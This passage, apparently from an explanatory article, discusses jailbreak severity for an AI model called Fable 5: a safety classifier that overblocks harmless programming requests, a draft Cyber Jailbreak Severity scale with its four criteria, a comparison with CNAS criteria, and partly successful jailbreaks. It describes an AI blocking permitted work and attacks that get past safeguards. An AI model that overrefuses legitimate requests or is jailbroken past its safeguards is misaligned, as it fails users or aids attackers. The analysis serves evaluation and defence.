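The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained about overblocking before the suspension. Anthropic hasn't said how much the false positive rate rose, so it is impossible to tell how many honest programmers lost help when it blocked this technique. In July, after the change, FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that test didn't measure the effect on harmless requests.

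### A scale for severity

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available.
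- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero.

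The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level, for example if the company can't fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

On the facts Anthropic reported, the Amazon bypass would probably be CJS-0, because other available models could produce everything in the report. If the technique could also find vulnerabilities that those models miss, the capability gain would be above zero and the other three criteria would count. Determining the level therefore requires testing the technique beyond the original report.

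The level also depends on timing. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to find this flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, since every scanner detects the flaw. Comparing with other tools makes sense for judging how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, but if several companies' models all gave the same harmful help, a jailbreak of any one of them could be rated CJS-0.

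CNAS had proposed its own four criteria a few days before Anthropic announced its draft. They overlap, but not completely:

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help, compared with what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests or tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it work for single answers, conversations or long agent tasks? | No separate criterion | Depth |
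| How many people could get or reproduce it? | Discoverability and ease of weaponisation | Diffusion |

The criterion for depth would have made the dispute over AISI's jailbreak easier to follow. AISI's jailbreak had worked on single questions, partly worked on tasks of several steps and not yet worked reliably on long tasks. Calling it "universal" or "not universal" leaves out these differences. OpenAI's procedure for Astra adds a useful measurement of how much ability a model keeps after a jailbreak, by running the jailbroken model on a benchmark.

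A severity scale also helps readers see what a company's claim leaves out. In its system card for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. If "critical" means CJS-4, that statement would still be true if Anthropic had found a high-severity jailbreak, one level below.
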